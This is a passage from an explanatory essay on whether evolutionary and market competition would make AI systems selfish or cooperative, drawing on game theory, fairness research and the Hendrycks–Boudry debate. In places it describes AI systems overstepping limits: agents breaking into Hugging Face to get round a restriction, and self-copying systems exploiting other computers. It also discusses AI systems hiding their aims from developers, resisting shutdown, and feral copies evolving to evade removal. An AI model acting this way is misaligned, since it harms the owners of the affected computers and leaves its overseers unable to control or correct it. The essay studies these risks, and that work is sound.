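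Having no rivals would also remove some of the pressure against kindness. An AI system that spends resources helping others may be outcompeted by a more selfish one, but a singleton can be generous without this risk. Bostrom sees another advantage in a good singleton, which is that it could change which traits succeed and so stop evolution from heading toward a terrible outcome.

He also thinks a singleton might last forever if it could prevent challengers from emerging. Small flaws in its values would then matter a great deal, since nobody outside it could force it to correct them. Some singletons could have internal checks, though, such as a world republic whose citizens might still be able to vote out its leaders. It therefore matters who controls the highest-level decisions and how.

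### Counting copies as independent parties

A world with millions of AI agents could have very few independent parties. Bostrom uses "agency" broadly enough that many individuals who share values can form a singleton. Copies of one model are an obvious candidate, because they share weights and may share goals. They can also expect one another to reason alike, which makes coordination easier. Their developer may be able to change all of them with one update.

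Suppose three AI inspectors must all approve a dangerous action before it can go ahead, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all three approve it is 0.1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but 10 per cent if they are copies that always make the same decision.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together, but copies with identical weights don't always share the same interests. One copy may bargain for a buyer and another for the seller, and two copies that each want the highest score for themselves may compete, as identical twins can compete for a job. Whether copies count as one party depends on what they want and whether they can coordinate, so we can learn little about the balance of power from the number of agents alone.

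### How evenly matched are the leading models?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Seventeen models took the lead after GPT-4, up to June 2026, and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

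Some of these models replaced an earlier one from the same company, and some led by less than the uncertainty in the scores. Using Epoch's data, Globaia counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one company to another. The lead was still changing in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

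The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives some idea of how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI found that this lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months in its earlier analysis of 2023 to 2025. For the four-month figure, it counted an open model as having caught up when the older closed leader was not clearly better. If the open model must score higher, the average lag is six months.

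Later tests mostly found lags of four to seven months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 with older closed models, as did the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent figures.

| Test | Lag of the open-weight model |
|---|---|
| General capability of GLM-5.2, released June 2026 (CAISI) | About 6 months |
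| Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 (AISI) | About 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| Cyber capability of GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies don't always release their best models. A developer's power also depends on more than what its models can do, which is all the tests measure. For example, a developer with many more chips can run more copies of an equally capable model. Benchmark scores and release dates also don't show how likely one system is to succeed in disabling another.

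### Will the gaps stay small?

So far, even large advantages in computing power have produced fairly short leads. In April 2026, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, but that US models were only about seven months ahead. Developers can also catch up through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. If this continues, a leader may have to keep innovating just to stay a few months ahead.

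AI systems that do AI research could change this. A developer with a better model could use it to build the next one faster, and then use that model to speed up research again. In July 2026, over 1,290 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that companies were close to automating AI research, as thezvi reports in *AI #179 Part 1*.

If AI progress sped up, rivals could stay the same number of months behind the leader and still become much weaker relative to it. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a six-month lead equals about 7 points. If automated research made progress ten times faster for everyone, a developer six months behind would be about 70 points behind. By comparison, the best score has risen by only 52 points since GPT-4, from 122 to 174, according to Globaia's figures.

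Whether research speeds up this way depends partly on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Suppose one improvement takes 12 months, and each later one requires twice as much research as the last. If every improvement makes research three times faster, the next takes 8 months and the one after that about 5. If every improvement makes research only 1.5 times faster, the next two take 16 and about 21 months, so progress slows even though AI systems are helping.

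Access to chips also matters because researchers need them to run experiments. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000. It also reports that OpenAI planned to use about eight times as much effective computing power for its automated research "intern" as DeepSeek had in total. If automated research works well, such differences in computing power could give the leading developers an advantage that others can't overcome through distillation. If experiments remain slow and expensive, they would limit the leaders too.

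A large lead in research also wouldn't immediately let a system disable its rivals. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that people who expect automated research to quickly produce advanced technologies often don't examine how hard those technologies are to build. New weapons may require factories and years of testing. Breaking into a rival's computers requires neither, so a lead in cyber capability could make w dangerously high much sooner.

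## Does uncertainty about one's future role produce fairness?

An agent strong enough to take most of what it wants might still prefer fair rules if it could be the weaker party later. People's positions often change. A good hunter can fall ill, and an employer may be looking for work a year later. Philosophers have used this uncertainty to define fairness, and Ken Binmore, the game theorist who criticised Gauthier, used it to explain how fairness evolved.

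### Choosing rules without knowing your place

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked people to imagine choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hid which position each would hold. He called this situation the original position. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar idea in 1953.

Suppose two people must choose a rule for dividing ten units of food, either 9 to 1 or 5 to 5. An extra unit helps a hungry person more than a well-fed one, so let the utility of x units be ln x, the natural logarithm of x. The even split gives each person ln 5, or about 1.61. Under the uneven rule, someone whose chance of getting the larger share is p can expect

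p ln 9 + (1 − p) ln 1 = 2.20p,

because ln 1 is 0. This is more than 1.61 only if p is above about 0.73. Someone who considers both roles equally likely therefore prefers the even split, and so does someone who expects the better role 70 per cent of the time.

The result depends on each extra unit of food being worth less than the one before. If every unit were worth the same, the uneven rule would give an average of 1 + 8p units, and anyone with a p above one half would choose it.

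Harsanyi concluded that people behind the veil would choose the rules with the highest average utility, whereas Rawls thought they would choose the rules that were best for the worst-off. Suppose an unequal rule also made people more productive, so that one person got 12 units and the other 4. The average utility would be 1.94, so Harsanyi would prefer this rule to the even split. Rawls would keep the even split because it gives the worse-off person 5 units instead of 4.

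But real people know who they are. Someone who already has the better role would have to pretend not to know it, and then stick to what they would have agreed to without that knowledge. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) objects that Harsanyi and Rawls simply assume people will do this.

### Lucky and unlucky hunters

Binmore's own theory, set out in *Natural Justice* (2005), starts with uncertainty that people actually faced. In *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), he imagines two foragers who look for food separately. On some days only one is lucky, and neither knows beforehand which it will be. Both can gain by agreeing to share, much as people gain from buying insurance. Vampire bats, which are likely to die after about sixty hours without food, similarly share blood even with unrelated roostmates, mostly ones that have helped them before.

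Suppose the lucky forager brings home 9 units of food and the unlucky one 1, and they agree to split the total evenly. Sharing on a lucky day lowers a forager's utility by ln 9 − ln 5, or 0.59. If each is lucky half the time, the agreement raises each forager's average daily utility by 1.61 − 1.10 = 0.51. A forager whose partner would end the agreement after one refusal should share if 0.51δ/(1 − δ) is more than 0.59, which requires a δ above about 0.54. But if she is lucky on 70 per cent of days, the agreement raises her average daily utility by only 0.07, and δ must be above 0.89.

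The foragers could also keep agreements other than an even split. If one always got 6 units and the other always got 4, both would still do better on average than without sharing. According to the folk theorem, patient players who keep meeting and can monitor each other can sustain as wide a range of deals as the conditional programs described earlier can. The foragers' main problem is therefore to settle on the same agreement without fighting over it.

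Binmore thinks fairness evolved to solve this problem in bands that had no leader to choose for them. He compares fairness to driving on the right in France and on the left in Japan, where having a shared rule matters more than which rule it is. He guesses that people first cared about their own possible bad luck and about their relatives, then began to treat some strangers as honorary relatives, and eventually learned to imagine being in anyone's place.

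In Binmore's theory, people share the gains from an agreement in proportion to weights that their culture gives them. Even equal weights can lead to an unequal split. For example, if one person could get 4 of the ten units without an agreement and the other could get none, they would end up with 7 and 3. Binmore also expects the weights to change over time until the "fair" outcome matches what the two would get by hard bargaining. This kind of fairness helps people avoid fights but does little to protect the weak from the strong.

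The economist Robert Sugden, who replied to Binmore's lecture, doubts that people settle everyday conflicts this way. At a crossroads, he gives way to whoever arrived first because he expects other drivers to do the same, not because he imagines being the other driver. Binmore accepts that most norms develop gradually through habit, but thinks fairness norms have a special structure. His case relies partly on how equally hunter-gatherers share food, but Singh and Glowacki argue that early human societies may have been more varied.

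### Genes and mongooses

Uncertainty about roles can also align interests without anyone having to imagine it. Most animals carry two copies of each gene and pass on only one to each offspring. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy a 50 per cent chance of being the one passed on.

Suppose an animal carries two versions of a gene and has ten offspring. If meiosis is fair, each version is passed to five of them on average. If one version makes the animal healthy enough to have twelve offspring, each is passed to six, so neither gets into more offspring than the other. In meiotic drive, one version gets into more than half of the eggs or sperm. If it gets into 90 per cent of them but reduces the number of offspring to eight, it is passed to 7.2 on average and the other version to 0.8, so it spreads even though it harms the animal.

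*The veil of ignorance can favour biological cooperation* (Queller and Strassmann, 2013) includes meiotic drive among the conflicts that ignorance can reduce. *Social justice, genomic justice, and the veil of ignorance* (Okasha, 2012) presents a biological counterpart to Harsanyi's theorem that avoids some of the objections to the original. Genes don't value fairness, but fair meiosis aligns their interests by giving each copy the same chance of being passed on, whatever it does for the animal.

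*A veil of ignorance can promote fairness in a mammal society* (Marshall, Johnstone and Thompson, 2021) tested a similar idea with mongooses, which raise their pups together and apparently can't tell whose are whose. The researchers gave extra food to half of the pregnant mothers in each group, and those mothers' pups were born larger. Afterwards, the mothers who had received extra food gave extra care to the other mothers' pups. *Ignorance breeds fairness* reports that the smaller pups caught up in size by three months and were just as likely to survive to one year. A mother who can't identify her own pups may do best to help whichever ones need it most.

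### Dividing a cake

The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied how equal sharing might spread without a veil of ignorance. In his models, two players each demand part of a cake. If their demands add up to more than the cake, neither gets anything. Otherwise, each gets what they demanded. Strategies that earn more than average become more common.

Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, ran this model with ten dimes from 100,000 random starting points.

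| Final population | Starting points that led there |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 |
| A more unequal mixture | 1,521 |

A mix of greedy and modest players can last because their demands add up to exactly one cake. Suppose half of a population demands two thirds of the cake and half demands one third. The greedy players succeed only when they meet modest players, which is half the time, so both types average one third. A newcomer who demands half also succeeds only against modest players and averages one quarter, so equal sharing can't spread.

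Now suppose players are more likely to meet their own type. Let e be the correlation, which works like the index of assortativity in Alger and Weibull's model. A rare player who demands half meets another of its kind with probability e. Greedy players also meet one another more often, so their numbers fall until each again finds a modest partner half the time. The player who demands half then averages e/2 + 1/4, which is more than one third when e is above 1/6.

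Computer simulations support this. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, found that the unequal outcome almost disappeared at a correlation of 0.2. Alexander and Skyrms got a similar result by placing 10,000 players on a grid, where each played its eight neighbours and copied the most successful one. Equal sharing took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, typically in about 16 generations. When they instead gave each player random neighbours every generation, equal sharing took over in only about 70 per cent of runs.

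But the correlation needs an explanation, and D'Arms and colleagues question whether it is realistic. Greedy players do best with modest partners, so they would avoid their own type if they could choose whom to play. Skyrms later wrote that he had intended only a modest claim about the origin of justice.

### When people are stuck in their roles

Players in these models have no labels to tell them apart, so a strategy that becomes common must do well against itself. If everyone demands 7 dimes, everyone earns nothing. Labels remove this limit because players can demand more from one group than from another.

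*Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) describes a population of greens and yellows who can each demand 3, 5 or 7 out of ten units. Suppose yellows always demand 7 from greens. A green who demands 3 gets 3, but one who demands 5 gets nothing because the total exceeds ten, so every green does best to accept the smaller share. The colours are arbitrary, and neither group has to be stronger at the start. Populations often reach such an outcome just because each player learns which demands work.

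Some differences between groups make unfairness more likely. A group that loses less when bargaining fails is slower to accept low offers and tends to end up with more. Members of a small group meet members of the large group more often than the reverse, so they adapt to it faster. They often learn to make cautious demands, which the large group then learns to exploit.

O'Connor also reports a model by Popa and colleagues in which unfair outcomes disappear if players can adopt the other group's label, because those who get less switch. Unfairness becomes less likely when labels are hard to read. In related work, Bright and colleagues found that powerful groups learn to rely on labels that are obvious and hard to change.

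Changing partners can help too, if people also change roles. Debove, Baumard and André argue that partner choice leads to fair shares when both sides have equally good alternatives. For example, suppose one member of each pair proposes how to divide 10 units, and the other can accept or give up half a unit to find a new partner. If people are equally likely to have either role next time, someone who leaves can expect an average of 5 units, minus the half unit, so they should refuse any offer below 4.5. But someone who never gets to propose can expect only another offer like the last one. If everyone offers 1 unit, that person would lose half a unit by leaving and gain nothing.

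### Is this fairness a value or a convention?

These theories mostly explain fairness as a convention. The forager with a δ of 0.9 shares because she may be unlucky tomorrow. If she learned that she would be lucky every day from now on, she would have no selfish reason to keep sharing, whereas someone who valued fairness for its own sake would continue.

Laboratory results don't settle which of these describes people. Alexander and Skyrms note that people who play the cake game in experiments always divide the cake equally, but demanding half is also the most profitable choice when everyone else demands half. D'Arms and colleagues doubt that a tendency to demand half amounts to having a concept of justice. Barrett and colleagues (1999) add that many people think unequal shares can be just, for example when one person did more of the work.

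Binmore says foragers share mostly because others would punish them if they didn't. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, replies that if the threat of punishment were enough to make selfish people cooperate, intuitions about justice would have given them no advantage. Binmore could answer that the intuitions helped people agree on one of the many possible bargains. But the intuitions could have done this as habits, without anyone caring about fairness.

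People can still come to care about a convention. Sugden says he considers it unfair when another driver breaks the rule at a crossroads, even though the rule began for convenience. Humans already had emotions, such as guilt and resentment, that could attach to conventions. An AI system may learn a convention without having anything like these emotions.

### AI systems that play one side or both

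A deployed AI system may have the same role for as long as people use it. A company's purchasing agent only buys, so it has no reason to support rules that would protect it as a seller. If developers kept training it by rewarding low prices, it would learn to offer the lowest price suppliers would accept.

In self-play, by contrast, a model trains against copies of itself and can take both sides. Whether this gives it a reason to be fair depends on how developers set up the training. Suppose a model playing the cake game can see which seat it is in, and always demands 9 in the first seat and 1 in the second. It can't get a higher reward in either seat by changing only its demand there. The seat numbers work like O'Connor's colours. The model's average reward over both seats is 5, the same as with an even split, so adding the two rewards together wouldn't favour fairness either.

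Developers could change this by hiding which seat each model occupies. A model that can't tell the seats apart and always makes the same demand will match its copy's demand, so the most it can successfully demand is 5. Hiding the seats may be difficult when models negotiate in words, because speaking order could distinguish them instead. Developers could also reward the natural logarithm of each share, which would give an average reward of 1.61 for the even split and 1.10 for the uneven one.

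In the earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents cooperated when they shared one evolved reward network, which hints that sharing matters. But the researchers also selected the shared networks by the group's total score, so we can't tell how much the sharing contributed.

A more direct test would train some models in only one role, some in both roles with visible labels, and some in both without labels. The researchers would then give every model the stronger role permanently and compare what it demanded. If the models trained without labels kept offering half, even after learning that their role would never change, this would be some evidence that they had learned more than a convention. But they might just be repeating a habit, so the researchers would also need to test whether they offered fair shares in unfamiliar kinds of bargaining.

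The roles of people and AI systems may be especially hard to change. A person can't become an AI system, and an AI system will usually be able to tell whether it is dealing with a person or another AI system. In O'Connor's models, fixed and obvious categories best support lasting unfairness, and a large difference in power would make such unfairness more likely.

An AI system might still expect to become the weaker party if newer systems are likely to overtake it. If it had goals it wanted to protect after that, it could benefit from a rule that the strong should treat the weak fairly. People would benefit only if the rule also covered them.

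## Is competition among AI systems Darwinian?

Newer AI systems keep replacing older ones, and developers build each version on whatever worked before. If this is a form of natural selection, we might be able to predict what AI systems will become from how selection shaped animals. Some researchers expect selection to make AI systems selfish, while others think AI development is too different from evolution in the wild for the comparison to hold.

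### What Lewontin's conditions require

Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection are variation, heredity and differences in how fast variants spread, and none of them requires genes. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks imagines companies adapting AI agents to their own needs. Some tell their agents not to break the law, but less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it.

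Suppose half of all agents are unscrupulous in this way, and companies make 1.1 copies of them for every copy of a law-abiding agent. A simple form of the Price equation, which describes evolutionary change in general, gives the change in their share, p:

Δp = h · Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is 1 for an unscrupulous agent and 0 for a law-abiding one, w is the number of copies an agent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) shows whether unscrupulous agents leave more copies than law-abiding ones, and h is how much of the difference between agents persists in their copies.

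In this example the covariance is 0.025. If the copies are exact, h is 1, and the share of unscrupulous agents rises by 0.025/1.05, or about 2.4 percentage points. The share wouldn't change if all agents were alike or all left equally many copies, because the covariance would be 0. It also wouldn't change if copies didn't resemble the originals, because h would be 0. Selection therefore needs all three conditions.

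With this advantage, unscrupulous agents would go from 1 per cent of the population to half of it in about 48 generations. That would take 1,200 years in a species with 25-year generations, but four years if companies replaced their agents every month.

### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. Different users want different agents, developers reuse designs and data from earlier models, and companies copy whatever works. The traits that help an agent spread aren't necessarily good ones. An agent that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is. A company will probably keep an agent that its daily operations depend on over one that is easy to switch off.

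He uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. An AI system that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish in this sense, but so would a spreadsheet that replaced a clerk. This kind of selfishness therefore doesn't imply a wish to harm anyone. More worryingly, he predicts that competition will also favour deception and power seeking.

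Hendrycks doesn't expect kinship to protect people. People and AI systems share no ancestry, so their relatedness, r in Hamilton's rule, is 0, and the rule wouldn't favour AI systems that sacrifice their own fitness to help people, however much people benefited. As Hendrycks points out, people are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and we wouldn't want AI systems to treat us the way we treat cows. Two copies of the same model have an r close to 1, so AI systems might favour one another.

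Reciprocity would protect people only while they had something to offer AI systems. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, because ravens can do little for them in return. Similarly, selection between groups could favour AI systems that worked with people only if mixed groups did better than groups of AI systems alone. It can also worsen relations between groups. Hendrycks gives the example of chimpanzees, which help members of their own troop and attack other troops.

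He also doubts that we can rely on AI systems to reason their way to kindness. For that to work, moral truths would have to exist and be discoverable, acting on them would have to be good for humans, and the systems would have to choose to act on them. He has more hope for deliberate measures, such as better training incentives, an artificial conscience, and coalitions of AI systems that restrain defectors much as foraging bands do.

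But selection can also make animals gentle toward those they aren't related to. Breeders made many dogs gentle with people by choosing which dogs had puppies.

### Selection with a breeder

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. The conditions can be met no matter who or what does the selecting. In the example above, suppose regulators shut down so many unscrupulous agents that those agents leave only 0.9 copies for every copy left by a law-abiding agent. By the same equation, the unscrupulous agents' share then falls from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent.

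According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. To show that AI systems will evolve, he uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes breeding. To show that they will become selfish, he relies on what selection did to wild animals, such as lions. In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that biologists see little theoretical importance in the difference between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they think it greatly affects what sort of creature results.

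They use a framework that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith published in 2009, in which being Darwinian is a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" according to features such as how accurately individuals reproduce and how much their success depends on their own traits rather than luck. Wild animal populations are typical cases, while most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves without varying. AI development differs from the typical case in several ways.

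| | Wild animals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of new variants** | Mutation and the shuffling of genes | Mostly changes that engineers expect to help |
| **Size of each change** | Usually small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| **Where traits come from** | Usually the parents | Earlier versions, but also rival models |
| **What controls copying** | The animals' own survival and mating | People who decide what to train and release |

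These differences aren't equally important. Bacteria also borrow genes from unrelated lineages, and this hasn't stopped natural selection from making them resistant to antibiotics. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that an AI system could evolve faster in a similar way, by finding and adding code that it needs to survive. Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on the fact that people guide selection. A breeder could select for docility even if variation were completely random.

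Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI models are more thoroughly domesticated than cats because people control how new models are made. GPT-5, for example, did not arise through competition among slightly different copies of GPT-4.

However, domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe. An army could select AI systems for how well they kill, and by this definition those systems would be domesticated. Breeders have also produced dangerous dogs, such as the American Bully XL, which can attack their owners. Breeding can also have unintended results. Boudry and Friederich mention potatoes that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

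Another possible problem is that a capable AI system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real aims, which a fox bred for tameness could not do. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For the explanation to be Darwinian, models would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

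This answers Hendrycks's evolutionary argument well, but it gives developers little reassurance because a model could also acquire an unwanted goal in a single training run and then hide it. Boudry and Friederich accept that their argument doesn't rule this out.

### When systems go feral

A domesticated population goes feral when people lose control of its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that losing such control over AI would be very dangerous. AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time could evolve a drive to preserve themselves and resist being switched off.

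*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can make a species less able to thrive in the wild, but many have returned to it. They keep some of the traits breeders gave them. A reader commenting on an essay by Boudry observed that feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Escaped AI systems might similarly stay docile for a time, but that time could be short if they produced new generations every few minutes.

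An AI system that escaped human control might also plan its own evolution, designing successors to serve its existing goals instead of producing random variants and letting the fittest survive. Boudry and Friederich don't count this as blind selection, so they see no particular reason for it to produce selfishness. But this planning wouldn't produce kindness either, unless the system already valued kindness.

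### The 2026 exchange in *PNAS*

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues published their paper in *PNAS* on evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Their distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios closely matches Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral systems, so the two sides mainly disagree about how stable human control is.

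In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry reviews the examples given by Müller and colleagues. In Tierra, a digital world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody decides which programs should succeed, and they have evolved into parasites and even parasites of other parasites. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which is closer to current AI development, uses a language model to rewrite coding agents and then tests the new versions. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving toward an ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

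Müller and colleagues also argue that intelligence makes AI different from farm animals. Breeders select cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that don't help the animals escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could remove the advantage that keeps people in control. Boudry answers that people have spent decades selecting chess programs for ability, and the programs now far outplay any human without being harder to control.

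A chess program can only choose chess moves, no matter how good it gets, but an agent that writes code can use the same skill to finish a task or to get around a restriction, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. This supports Müller and colleagues' point that control can get harder as ability increases. It doesn't show that more capable systems will want to dominate people, a claim Boudry denies.

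The two sides also disagree about open-weight models. Müller and colleagues think the spread of these models looks more like an ecosystem than a farm, because nobody controls all the copying. Boudry compares it to crop breeding in the Middle Ages, which thousands of farmers did without any central plan. He thinks having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction. His argument is convincing for traits that only some users want, but less so for traits that help a model spread regardless of what its users want, such as seeming more useful than it is.

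If AI systems started to reproduce on their own, attempts to remove them could make the survivors harder to remove, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program are running, and 1,000 have a heritable change that helps them hide. A clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 10 per cent of those with the change.

| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Hidden share |
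|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| **After one clean-up** | 9,990 | 900 | 8% |
| **After two clean-ups** | About 100 | 810 | 89% |

The two clean-ups remove 99.9 per cent of copies, but if the survivors multiply, most of the new population will be good at hiding. Boudry accepts this argument. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and well-behaved AI systems help hunt the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. However, a parasite usually needs its host, and a feral AI system might not always need people.

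In July, *PNAS* published a letter by Boudry, condensed from his essay, and a reply from Müller and colleagues. Boudry says they overstate how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues answer that developers can judge complicated systems only by how they behave, which makes rare disasters hard to find. For example, if a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of missing the failure. Over a billion tasks, the model would fail about 1,000 times.

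Some of the self-copying AI systems they cite exploited weaknesses in other computers without permission. With so much at stake, they think governments should act before scientists are certain of the danger.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders always judged animals this way, since until recently they knew nothing about genes. But a hidden fault in a model affects every copy at once, whereas one in a cow affects only that cow and perhaps its calves. He also objects that caution can do harm, citing countries that suspended a COVID vaccine because of blood clots, although the disease caused more clots than the vaccine. He nevertheless supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

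In the letter *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest judging whether a system is approaching an ecosystem scenario by checking whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes persist, how new variants arise, what determines which ones succeed, and what the system can reach outside its own environment. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions but can't start new copies meets only part of this test. They also propose that developers keep records of each system's ancestry and set limits in advance, such as never letting an agent obtain its own cloud computers.

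### What exact copying changes

A human parent passes on only half of their genes, so even the kindest person can't have a child exactly like themselves, but a developer can copy a model's weights exactly, as many times as it wants. This makes inheritance almost perfect, but it also means there is little variation among the copies for selection to act on.

In plants and animals, cells usually make no more than about one lasting error per ten billion base pairs they copy, according to research that Boudry and Friederich cite. At that rate, copying the 3 billion bases of the human genome once would produce 0.3 errors on average, and errors accumulate over the many cell divisions between parent and child. Computers make copying errors too, but software can discard any copy whose hash differs from the original's. Copying errors therefore produce hardly any variation in AI models' weights.

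The Price equation measures selection as the covariance between a trait and reproductive success, which is zero if the trait does not vary. If a company deletes half of a model's million copies, the remaining half have the same weights and tendencies as before. Selection can change the weights in use only by favouring one version or model family over another. A foraging band that killed a bully removed some of the genes that made him a bully, but deleting one copy of a model that cheats a customer leaves every other copy just as likely to cheat. To remove the tendency, the developer has to retrain or replace the whole family.

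There are far fewer model families than there were human ancestors, so chance and circumstance can strongly influence which traits spread. Hendrycks notes that Internet Explorer benefited for years from Microsoft's monopoly, regardless of the browser's quality. An AI model could similarly spread because its developer also sells phones. A model's traits also spread together. If customers choose a dishonest model because it programs well, its dishonesty spreads too. In animals, sexual reproduction shuffles genes, which gradually separates such traits.

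*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) adds that AI development largely or entirely lacks several things natural selection normally works with, including large populations of variants, a steady supply of new variation, and life cycles that end in death. A developer can store an old model and bring it back years later, which no species can do with an extinct ancestor.

But AI agents can inherit more than weights. Rana and Singh think adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and merged models should also count as genetic material. They would also track agents' instructions and memories. Suppose 1,000 agents have the same weights but different memories, and a company starts each new agent with the memories of its most profitable one. This population could evolve quickly even if the weights never changed.

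AI systems can also pass on what they learn, because a model built from another model's weights starts with whatever the earlier one learned. A blacksmith's children, by contrast, don't inherit the muscles he built at work. Estep compares pretraining to Lamarckian inheritance, the old idea that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that evolvable AI could improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Luc Steels, who co-wrote a paper on evolvable AI, finds its potential speed "deeply alarming".

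People can pass on a lesson in kindness only through culture, but a developer who trained a model to be kinder could build every later version from that model's weights. The kindness could last even if it didn't help the models spread, as long as nobody trained it away or chose another model. Dishonesty that a model learned from badly designed rewards could last just as long.

### Neither selfish nor cooperative by default

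If selection among AI systems is mostly weak and guided by people, neither the selfishness of wild animals nor the kindness of humans gives us much reason to expect the same trait in AI. Both traits depended on some variants leaving more descendants than others over many generations. Anyone who rejects Hendrycks's argument because AI development isn't Darwinian enough can't then rely on natural selection to make AI systems cooperative.

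Selfish behaviour could still arise without evolution. An AI system with almost any goal might try to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't achieve that goal afterwards. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument aside in their paper because it doesn't depend on evolution. Boudry elsewhere calls it weak and speculative. Cooperative values could also come from sources other than evolution, such as human text or direct training.

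In an ecosystem scenario, natural selection would become important again, but it might favour selfishness more readily than cooperation. Systems that copied themselves would need computing power, so selection would favour those that were good at getting it. It would favour cooperation only where cooperating helped systems spread, for example because they met the same partners repeatedly. Even then, they might cooperate only with one another.

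If people select AI systems the way breeders select animals, the effect on cooperation depends on which models developers keep and customers buy. Selection has no inherent tendency to make the systems more or less cooperative.

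## Does competition among AI developers favour cooperative systems?

AI developers compete for customers and investment, which could make their products more ruthless or more cooperative. Competition between groups can favour cooperation because a group whose members work together may beat one whose members don't. Some researchers think this is how human norms of honesty and sharing came to extend well beyond family and friends.

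### When groups compete

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich are the best-known advocates of this theory, called cultural group selection. They argue that a norm can spread between groups in three ways. A group with a helpful norm may defeat or outgrow its neighbours, other groups may imitate it, or people may move there and adopt the local customs.

Within each group, however, people who ignore the norm still do better than those who follow it. Suppose two villages have 100 people each, and each villager starts with 10 points. A cooperator gives up 1 point to produce 5, which the whole village shares equally. In the next generation, each villager has followers in proportion to their points.

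| | First village | Second village | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators at the start** | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| **Cooperator's points** | 13 | 10 | |
| **Other villagers' points** | 14 | 11 | |
| **Cooperators in the next generation** | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

The share of cooperators falls in each village but rises overall, because the more cooperative village grows faster. A two-level version of the Price equation separates the two effects:

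Δp̄ = Cov(W, p)/W̄ + E(W · Δp)/W̄.

Here p is the share of cooperators in a village, W is the village's average score, and bars mark averages over both villages. The first term, which measures competition between villages, adds 3 percentage points, and the second, which measures change within villages, subtracts 1.3.

The first term is zero if the villages are equally cooperative, or if cooperation makes no difference to how well a village does. The differences between villages also have to last. If everyone moved to a random village after one generation, both villages would be about 52 per cent cooperators, and from then on cooperation would only decline.

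### How different do the groups have to be?

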